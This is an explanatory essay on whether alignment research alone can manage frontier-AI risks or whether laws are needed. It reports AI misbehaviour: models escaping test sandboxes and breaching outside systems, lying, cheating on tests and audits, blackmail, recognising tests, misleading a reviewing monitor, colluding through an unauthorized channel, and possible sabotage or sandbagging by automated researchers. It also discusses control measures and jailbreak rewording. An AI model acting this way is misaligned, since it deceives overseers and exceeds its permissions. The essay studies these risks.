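# Can scientific progress alone manage the risks of advanced AI, or are legal safeguards needed?

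## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their likely successors. The industry calls them frontier models, and few companies can build them. Guariglia (2026) counted five such companies in the United States in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Researchers, companies and campaign groups disagree about how to keep these systems from doing serious harm. Technical optimists expect research and engineering to solve the main risks, though some also want regulation. Civil-liberties advocates start from legal limits on what the state may do to people. They believe that even an AI system that works is dangerous in the hands of police or intelligence agencies, and that technical research cannot remove this danger.

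The two groups often fail to address each other's concerns because they picture different failures. Technical optimists mostly fear AI that does not do what its makers want, while civil-liberties advocates mostly fear AI that does exactly what a government wants. Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the subcommittee in June 2026 that the question was how to rein in "the agencies that would unleash AI on the American public", as Legis1, an outlet that covers Congress, reported. A researcher who worries about machines that outwit their makers would think this misses the point, since such a machine would be dangerous whoever owned it. But in Guariglia's view, a breakthrough that made AI more obedient would not restrain those agencies.

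### Three risks

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it. Small cases have already happened. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated testing environment in the summer of 2026, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that its model Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during tests. These incidents were far less serious than the catastrophe that worries researchers, but they suggest that the risk is more than hypothetical.

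When criminals misuse AI, the system obeys its user, and the harm comes from what the user intends. At the June hearing, Sandra Joyce, a Google executive, testified that the company had for the first time confirmed evidence of cybercriminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

States can misuse AI too, against foreigners or against their own people. According to CBS News, a group linked to Iran tried to get targeting recommendations against US naval forces from Claude. Civil-liberties advocates focus mainly on domestic misuse, especially mass surveillance, which means collecting or analysing information on large numbers of people without individual suspicion. Lawyers dispute its legal boundaries. Guariglia points to China, where the government combines social media monitoring, cameras and facial recognition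 to locate dissidents. At the hearing, he urged members to think about American models in the same way as Chinese ones, because the United States lacks the privacy and surveillance laws that would set them apart.

Much of the confusion between the camps comes from the word "alignment". It means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, whoever they are, but usage varies. TIME describes alignment research as work on making AI systems behave as their creators intend, while CBS News describes alignment as matching "humans' intentions and values". If an aligned system had to respect the values of humanity at large, it would refuse to help oppress anyone, and the claim that alignment solves the main risks would be close to true by definition. Under the narrower meaning, a surveillance system that reliably finds every dissident its operator wants found is well aligned.

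Preventing loss of control over AI can even make misuse by states worse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders. Trained human soldiers are more likely to object, he writes, and a force of obedient machines removes that check. A developer can train its system to refuse certain orders, but then someone has to decide whether the developer's refusal or the customer's instruction prevails. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over this question in 2026.

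### Tests, compute and rules

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and developers use the results to decide whether to train the system further or release it. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public in September 2026 because the model did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorized. Testing can reveal failures, but it cannot prove that every significant one is gone, as Singh points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

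Compute is the processing power developers use to train or run AI systems. A regulator can measure it before anyone knows what a new model can do, so proposals for mandatory testing, including Amodei's, often apply only to models above a compute threshold.

Much of what governs advanced AI in the United States is weaker than a binding rule, which is a legal duty backed by penalties. For instance, the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. At the hearing two days later, Representative Seth Magaziner raised the possibility of a law to make the framework mandatory. Amodei sees some merit in voluntary commitments because a company can change them when they turn out to address the wrong danger, which is much harder with legislation. But a company can also change them when they become expensive.

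### Who holds which view

The dispute involves two claims. The first is that technical progress is necessary, because no law can make a developer apply a safety method that nobody has invented. The second is that technical progress is sufficient, so that society needs no new legal safeguards once researchers have the method. Several of the best-known figures accept the first claim but reject the second. The first claim is very plausible for the risk of losing control of AI, but much less so for domestic surveillance, because Congress could forbid an agency to buy people's location data without waiting for any research.

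Safe Superintelligence comes closest to claiming that scientific progress alone is enough. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. The term means an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. The company describes both safety and capabilities as technical problems to be solved through engineering and scientific breakthroughs, and says its business model protects work on both from short-term commercial pressure. Singh, drawing on *The Economist*, puts its reported funding at $8 billion. Outsiders can hardly judge the approach. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) noted in July that the company had given no public demonstration in two years, and that the chipmaker Nvidia invested only after gaining rare access to its secret research.

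Sutskever is a poor example of someone who thinks science is enough. While still at OpenAI, he and his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed a statement that the public should democratically set the limits and goals of superintelligent systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The website of the company he has since founded does not mention law, but that is weak evidence that he thinks law is unnecessary.

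Jan Leike works on alignment at Anthropic. He left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that the problem looks increasingly solvable, but that nobody has yet solved it for systems well beyond human ability.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for helping develop deep learning, leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio felt "desperate" three years earlier but is now very confident that researchers can build systems without hidden agendas. He does not think a technical solution is enough, because the wrong people could use even a safe method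 for political ends.

Amodei holds both views more fully than anyone else discussed here. He wants binding safety tests for his own industry and new civil-liberties limits on the state, and he worries that it is unsafe to entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. His company sells frontier models, so his proposals would also shape the market it competes in, which is a reason to read them closely but not to assume they are wrong.

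The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US nonprofit that defends privacy and free expression in digital technology, with more than 30,000 dues-paying members. It wants Congress to restrict government surveillance and opposes any use of generative AI for mass surveillance. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University's law school, works on many of the same surveillance laws. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center co-wrote a 2024 article calling for transparency about national-security uses of AI. Guariglia cites the article when he argues that excessive secrecy hides risks from Congress. Neither group's argument depends on who is president. Hamadanchy, another witness with civil-liberties concerns, told House members that both Democratic and Republican administrations had abused their surveillance powers.

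EFF wants legal limits on the state, but not on which AI models companies may release. In his testimony, Guariglia defends the right of companies to research and release frontier models without government permission, and calls limits on which models they may release neither appropriate nor necessary. For AI's security risks, including hacking, he recommends technical measures: prompt software updates and programming languages that rule out whole classes of bugs. Amodei agrees with EFF that Congress should stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to get around the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Unlike EFF, he thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model.

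OpenAI also mixes the views. Its *Built for broad benefit* calls for systems aligned with human intent and warns against concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals.

Others resist new legal duties on developers without claiming that science will settle everything. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, says that companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings are "becoming a panic". At the June hearing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, asked for better information-sharing between companies and government rather than new mandates. Anthropic's membership is in some tension with its chief executive's call for binding tests.

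### What "science alone" requires

For scientific progress to manage the risks without new legal safeguards, researchers have to find a working method in time, every developer that matters has to adopt it, and nobody can use the resulting system against the public. Only the first condition is mainly a matter of science.

Even the optimists are unsure whether a solution will come in time. Bengio told Fortune that one could come within "a reasonable number of years", and he hopes it will come before AI systems become powerful enough for their misalignment to do terrible damage. Leike warns that AI has begun to automate AI research, which could speed up capabilities and leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

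Whether laboratories adopt safety measures depends on competition. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they believe cautious laboratories fall behind without shared rules, and that OpenAI says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A leading developer is thus acknowledging that competition can keep a laboratory from using a safety measure it already has. The proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

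The number of developers that matter may also grow quickly. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, acknowledged at the June hearing that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only a few months behind the most advanced models. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches misalignment, thinks political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety work, could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

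The civil-liberties case raises doubts about the condition that nobody turns the system against the public. Leike concedes that the techniques that improve a model's behavior could also make it malicious, and that an "evil version" of Claude would be easy to produce. Bengio's answer is a board with a mission grounded in democratic values, which decides with whom LawZero collaborates and how it shares its work. The board may restrain LawZero, but not a government that obtains the method from someone else.

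Some invented figures show how the conditions combine. Say the chance of finding a method in time is 0.8. If researchers find it, the chance that every relevant developer adopts it is 0.6. If both of those things happen, the chance that nobody turns the system against the public is 0.7. The chance of all three is the product:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336, or about 0.34

These values are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. A person can be confident about each step and still have little reason to be confident in the whole. Making scientific success certain would raise the product to only 0.42, while keeping the chance of scientific success at 0.8 and raising adoption from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the product to about 0.50.

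Each later figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the calculation does not require the steps to be independent. But this makes the later figures hard to choose, because they depend on how the earlier steps succeeded. A cheap method that also improved the product would spread more readily than a costly one, and a more dependable system might tempt a government more. The result of 0.34 covers only the route on which all three conditions hold, so it is not the overall chance that things go well. It leaves out, for example, a world in which researchers find no method and developers therefore do not build the dangerous system.

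Relying on law alone also works only if the legislature acts in time, agencies obey, and outsiders can find out when agencies don't. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass a bill against warrantless government purchases of personal data, but in June 2026 Guariglia was still asking Congress to enact it.

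## How research is meant to make AI systems safe

Researchers have to invent a safety method before developers can adopt it. Jan Leike and his colleagues at Anthropic want to align today's models well enough that they can do alignment research on their successors. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero want instead to build a system that estimates what is true and what will happen but has no goals of its own.

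Both groups are responding to the way companies train current models. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of human writing. The developer then trains it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a task, a scoring system grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Either stage can produce unwanted behavior. People in the training text lie, compete and try to stay alive, and a network that learns to continue their writing may pick up the same habits. Reinforcement learning can encourage cheating on the task or flattering the person who grades it, if that earns a high score.

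Pretraining has also given researchers a reason for hope. In the 2010s many AI systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and nobody had an obvious way to teach them what people value. Models that learn from human writing start with a fair understanding of what people value. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who makes this point, told Transformer that he quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He also thinks developers can fail and try again, since no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. These are informed judgments rather than measurements, and 5 percent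 is still higher than some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

### Training models to align their successors

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike proposes an easier goal than aligning a superintelligence directly. Researchers would first align a current model, using methods that work because people can still read and understand what the model does. They would then improve it until it is about as good at alignment research as they are, and trustworthy enough to do that research honestly. The model would work on aligning more capable models, and researchers could check its results because the work is in their own field. Leike reasons that if people could ever figure out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability could too.

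Leike's evidence that the first step is going well comes mostly from automated audits. One AI system, the auditor, puts the model under test into a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI system judges the transcript. Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about new models to write an internal memo. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests. But by the audits' measure, Anthropic's Claude models from September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May. Blackmail and similar behavior fell to almost zero after the team added some fairly simple training data.

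A model might score well on an audit because it recognizes that it is being tested. Leike's team found that some training data made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests, and removed that data. The model then noticed tests less and behaved better, though one would expect it to behave worse if it had been behaving well only for the auditor. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a company testing its own product with its own tools. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, though the best measure available, and says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

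He also has evidence that models are becoming capable enough to help. By the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. That shows the tools save a lot of work, but they are still some way from being researchers who can decide what to study.

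### Anthropic's test of automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that researchers can already measure with public benchmarks. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (harmful requests designed to get past a model's safety training) and reward hacking (exploiting the score instead of doing what the user wants).

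For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to fix it in a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on and started again. A run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, math skills or ability to follow instructions.

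The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covers:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect, has closed half of the 0.60 gap. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give about 0.43, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary average. If a method brings no improvement on one benchmark, the combined score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by excelling on one test and neglecting the others.

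According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are more convincing than the main scores because the agents were not trying to improve them.

For comparison, Chen and his co-authors recruited 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. Running the model cost about $4 an hour for each agent, while the human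 researchers were paid $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The agents could test a method, see its score and improve it, while the humans submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. For example, if 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved each score by five points, the top score would be about 13 points too high on average. The human group also may not have included the strongest researchers in the field, since those at leading laboratories have more time and resources.

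One of Anthropic's headline figures overstates the advantage of automated methods over human researchers. On deception, automated methods closed 85 percent of the gap, while six human researchers closed an average of 20 percent. But the automated figure averages only the best results from several runs, while the human figure includes all six researchers. For the best method from each side, Anthropic says only that Claude's performed 20 percent better.

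The agents needed little originality to get these results. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not affect their performance, but all of them had already read the human literature. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. The title of the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is bolder than the paper's claim, which is limited to failures that researchers already understand well.

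A smaller experiment came closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but the agent was trying to raise the same audit score used to measure its success, and Anthropic's full training is meant to deal with many problems besides these ten. The result also doesn't show that a model can align a successor far beyond its own ability, since Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability and the early Opus scored 158.

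A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

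### Why the helper may not be enough

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, also wants to automate alignment research. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, he argues that researchers have so far met only the easy version of the problem. They can read a transcript, see that a model misbehaved and correct the behavior. If a system were smarter than the people overseeing it, they could not be sure which behavior was bad, and so could not reliably correct it.

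Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards gathering money and influence, and it may also produce a system with lasting goals of its own. That system would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals. Around the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from this kind of training at 20 to 25 percent. He says developers have done little of it so far, so today's good audit results are weak evidence about its effects.

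The misaligned models that researchers have studied so far were also easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad intentions in their reasoning. This may not last, since OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor.

Experiments also cannot settle every question in alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, where the main way to check an argument is for people to think about it. Testing whether a training method reduces sycophancy on a benchmark is empirical, while judging whether an argument for the safety of a superintelligence leaves out some important danger is largely conceptual. Experts already disagree about which existing conceptual work is any good, and an automated researcher could produce thousands of pages of plausible argument that nobody can evaluate.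 Chen and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Bowkis and others, warn that an automated researcher's errors can pass unnoticed where human judgment is the only check.

A reader who replied to Leike's essay added that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If one model, or several closely related ones, did most of the research, they could all make the same mistake and approve one another's work. Anthropic's August study already has a mild form of this problem, since Opus 4.8 both did the research and monitored it for cheating.

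Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where success is difficult to measure. He thinks automated researchers could make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results. Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical work first and using it to develop better ways to check the rest. This order is sensible, but it only works if the easier research produces the tools for checking the harder research before anyone needs them.

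An automated researcher also has to be both capable and trustworthy. People can easily supervise a weak model, but it will not contribute much. A model that matches the best human researchers could do far more, but it might also be able to sabotage its research or deliberately hold back its best work. We usually have reasons beyond the paper itself to believe that a human colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that we may lack such reasons with an AI system, so we would have to rely more on checking the paper. Hubinger sees a risk of circularity, because making the automated researcher trustworthy might require solving some of the hard problems it is supposed to solve.

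Researchers in AI control try to arrange a model's work so that the model cannot easily do harm even if it is misaligned, for example by having other systems check everything it produces. Hubinger values this as a second line of defense that would let people get useful research out of a model they do not fully trust, but he expects it to work only for models below some level of ability.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, doubts that AI can take over safety research. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he accepts that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but he thinks the improvement is too slow because people are also trusting models with more important tasks. He expects alignment to require many rounds of experiments on honesty, following instructions and monitoring large numbers of agents, rather than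 one clever idea that an AI system doing research might suddenly find. AI can assist with those experiments, but companies will keep using models in riskier settings while the research goes on, so he thinks it would be dangerous to wait for AI to solve the problem.

In early 2026, Barak wrote that models showed little sign of scheming or colluding, which encouraged him because it allows developers to use one model to monitor another. Lu and Bengio (2026) describe in *AI Safety* how some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately later exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel.

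The objection about time is the hardest to answer with more research. Even a trustworthy automated researcher needs months or years to do its work, and the same technology also speeds up the development of more powerful models. Carlsmith therefore considers restraint in building those models extremely important. Developers would have to slow down by choice, by agreement or because a law required it.

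### Building a predictor without goals

Bengio's plan, Scientist AI, tries to avoid the problem of aligning an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's central part, the Predictor. A user gives it a statement and some context, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. It can answer questions about what people want and what an action would cause, but it is meant to have no preference about what happens.

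The training data differ from a chatbot's because software first turns every source into a record of something that someone observed. Direct measurements, results of computations and mathematical proofs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a certain person or organization made a claim at a certain time. If a company announces that its product is safe, the record contains only the announcement. The Predictor has to assess separately whether the product is safe when explaining why the company said so. The designers hope this will let the Predictor learn about human goals and lies without adopting them.

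The correct answer during training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a statement should have once one has taken all the evidence into account. The calculation starts from a prior, a probability assigned before seeing the evidence, and asks how well each possibility explains what was observed. Take the company and its product, with invented numbers. Suppose 70 percent of such products are safe. Companies announce that a product is safe 95 percent of the time when it is, and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. After the announcement, the probability that the product is safe is:

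(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 0.73

The announcement hardly matters, because the company would probably have made it anyway. Now an independent laboratory tests the product, and it fails. Safe products fail this test 5 percent of the time and unsafe ones 60 percent, whatever the company has said. The probability becomes:

(0.665 × 0.05) / (0.665 × 0.05 + 0.240 × 0.60) ≈ 0.19

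A system that imitates what people write might keep repeating that the product is safe, while the Predictor should answer 19 percent even if people dislike that answer.

A real Predictor would have to weigh a vast number of possible explanations of everything in its data. No computer can do this exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates whether each is true and combines the estimates. People can inspect the statements it relied on.

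### Why the Predictor should not acquire goals

The argument depends on what training rewards. The data are fixed, so the posterior is fixed too, and the Predictor scores well only by coming close to it. Nothing that happens in the world after the Predictor answers can change its score. The paper calls this consequence-invariant training.

If people trust a system that predicts a run on a bank, they may withdraw their money and cause the run. A system rewarded when its forecasts come true could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Under Bengio's design, the Predictor may estimate the effects of publishing a forecast, but it is not rewarded for causing a run. The developers may add what happened to the data for a later version, but they must not use it to choose between versions based on their effects.

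Hubinger's experience gives this idea some support. He and his co-authors argued in 2023 that training a system purely to predict should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and he thinks the evidence since then has mostly confirmed this. Bengio is more worried about pretraining on ordinary text, because the network learns to imitate people, including their drives. Both think it is dangerous to reward a system for what it achieves in the world.

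Removing the reward does not rule out a harmful system that arises by accident. To cover that possibility, Bengio and his co-authors prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. It is the largest share that would be dangerous among randomly generated Predictors with about the same amount of error. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the upper limit would be 100%, so the formula would provide no information about the risk.

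Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the disasters they have in mind need many mistakes that fit together. The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. It estimates how much an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In their example, for a chatbot to slowly damage the mental health of 100 people, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 important moments for each person. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>.

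They say this is only an illustration and that the proof does not assume independence. This matters because a network's mistakes are often related. If it failed to understand one form of manipulation, it might misjudge thousands of conversations for the same reason, and the chance of that could be far higher than if its mistakes were independent. The proof is short once one accepts that C has a limit. Nobody can calculate C or R directly, so whether the limit is reassuring depends on the assumptions behind them.

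| What has to be true | Why the argument needs it | What supports it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software can separate facts from claims | The Predictor might otherwise learn hearsay as fact | A list of requirements, without a finished algorithm |
| The best explanations of the data refer to facts about the world as well as to what people say | Answers should describe the world, not common opinion | An informal argument that researchers can test |
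| With enough computing power, training comes close to the posterior | The guardrail depends on accurate estimates | An assumption |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of error | This keeps R small | An argument about coordinated mistakes, which nobody has yet established for particular cases |
| Training does not favor dangerous Predictors | This keeps C small | The absence of any reward for consequences |
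| An ideal Predictor would recognize the relevant dangers | Honest answers can still be ignorant | Developers would have to check this for each use |

Researchers could show that some of these assumptions are wrong, for example by training many Predictors and finding that dangerous ones are common, but finding none would not prove safety. Bengio and his co-authors also assume that nobody has selected the training data to steer the result.

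### What happens when someone builds an agent on top

A company that wants software to book flights or run a laboratory needs a system that can act as well as estimate probabilities. Bengio proposes putting the Predictor inside a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the Predictor and selects the next action. Before installing a software update, for example, the scaffold might use the Predictor to estimate how likely the update is to interrupt an essential service. It would install the update only if the estimated risk was below a limit set by people.

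The complete system could pursue a goal effectively even if the Predictor has none. Someone could write a program that uses the Predictor to find which of a thousand actions is most likely to ruin a competitor, carries out that action, and repeats the process the next day. Each answer might be honest, but the program would still be an agent. The scaffold can also include another AI model that has goals, with the Predictor acting only as a check on it. The safety proof therefore covers the Predictor alone, not agents that use it or several Predictors that interact.

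The guardrail also works less well for agents. The proof treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, which is reasonable if nothing happens when the answer is withheld, but an agent may cause harm by stopping halfway through an operation. Many small actions, each below the limit, could also add up to a serious risk, and the paper leaves it to the builders of each system to show that this won't happen.

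### Timing and control

Scientist AI may arrive too late. The 2026 paper describes a design and argues for its safety, but does not test a working system. The full version cannot start from an existing language model, because such models have already learned to imitate people. Its designers would have to train a new model, and they have not finished the method for preparing its training data. They believe it could match the predictive ability of ordinary language models given the same data and computing power, but they have not shown this. Meanwhile, companies are already selling agents, and Leike warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Bengio could test the approach sooner by adapting an existing model, but the same safety argument would not apply to the result.

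Even if Scientist AI arrives in time, it will not resolve Bengio's worry about political misuse, which is why he considers a technical solution insufficient. The safety proof does not cover people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to cause harm. For example, an intelligence agency might ask which residents of a city probably organized a protest. The guardrail would block the answer only if its operators had defined helping to find protesters as a harm, and an agency that ran its own copy could write its own definition.

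Other researchers who believe that safe AI is technically possible also want more than research. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said in December 2025 that companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to levels people accept from nuclear reactors, as Transformer reported. He does not expect them to do it without regulation. Barak thinks the worst news in AI safety is that society is unprepared, and he lists laws to protect democracy and individuals among the missing preparations. He also doubts that governments would make good use of a pause in AI development.

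Lu and Bengio treat Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several. Their design adds limits on the tools and networks an agent can reach, independent checks before important actions, and monitoring through a separate channel that the agent cannot alter. They also want companies and countries to share evidence about failures, because no single organization sees enough of them. These measures need someone with authority to set common requirements, although Lu and Bengio do not say which measures the law should require.

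The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts that Bengio chairs, supports this caution about relying on any one safeguard. Its 2026 edition, published in February, found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. Users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave after release. The experts recommend using several safeguards together. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were unrelated, but they would still miss one in ten if the same attacks got past all three.

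## Whether developers use the safety methods they have

Safety methods don't protect anyone if developers skip them to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that temptation. The model helps explain events in 2026, when leading AI companies slowed down several times and complained that it was hard to do so alone.

### A model of the race

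Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Luck gives each team a capability, c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so they count against it:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster then depends only on that team's level of caution, s. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a caution level of 0.8 has a one in five chance of causing one.

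Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Consider two teams, A and B, with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. If they are equally cautious, each wins half the time. If A then lowers its caution, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, a gain worth 0.01 × s. But the half of races it would have won anyway become riskier, a loss of 0.01 × 0.5. When s is 0.9, the gain is 0.009 and the loss is 0.005, so A lowers its caution, and B has the same reason to. They stop at 0.5, where the gain equals the loss, and the race ends in disaster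 half the time.

Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed fully cautious, but half of those wins now end in disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss what happens if A alone insists on full caution, but one can work it out from their assumptions:

| Situation | A's caution | B's caution | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams race | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
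| A is fully cautious, but B doesn't know | 1 | 0.50 | 12.5% | 44% |
| A is fully cautious, and B knows and adjusts | 1 | 0.82 | 33% | 12% |
| A rule holds both to full caution | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |

If A is more careful without B knowing, A gives up most of its chance of winning and hardly reduces the danger. If B knows, it can be more careful too, and the danger falls sharply. A also succeeds a third of the time, up from a quarter in the original race. But once B is more careful, A could do better still by secretly cutting its own caution to about 0.70, so B has good reason to doubt A's promise unless someone can check it.

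Teams also tend to take less care when there are more of them or when the enmity between them is greater. If n teams with enmity e know nothing about anyone's capability, equilibrium caution is μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. In the example, having five teams instead of two would raise the chance of disaster to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams would lead them to take full precautions.

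The danger also grows when teams learn how capable they are. If A and B each know their own capability, the chance of disaster in the example rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes large risks to catch up. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by e. When e is 1, a team ahead by 0.3 chooses a caution of only 0.3, because more would tempt the runner-up to cut its own precautions and overtake.

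The model leaves out much of what might make companies careful. Its race happens once and has one winner, while real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from a small accident before a large one. They may also lose customers, staff and political goodwill after an accident. Repeated games can sustain cooperation, but Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that this requires patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe, and AI companies cannot observe one another's training. The model also has no government. Its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas real developers disagree about the risk, and whoever underestimates it most has the least reason to slow down.

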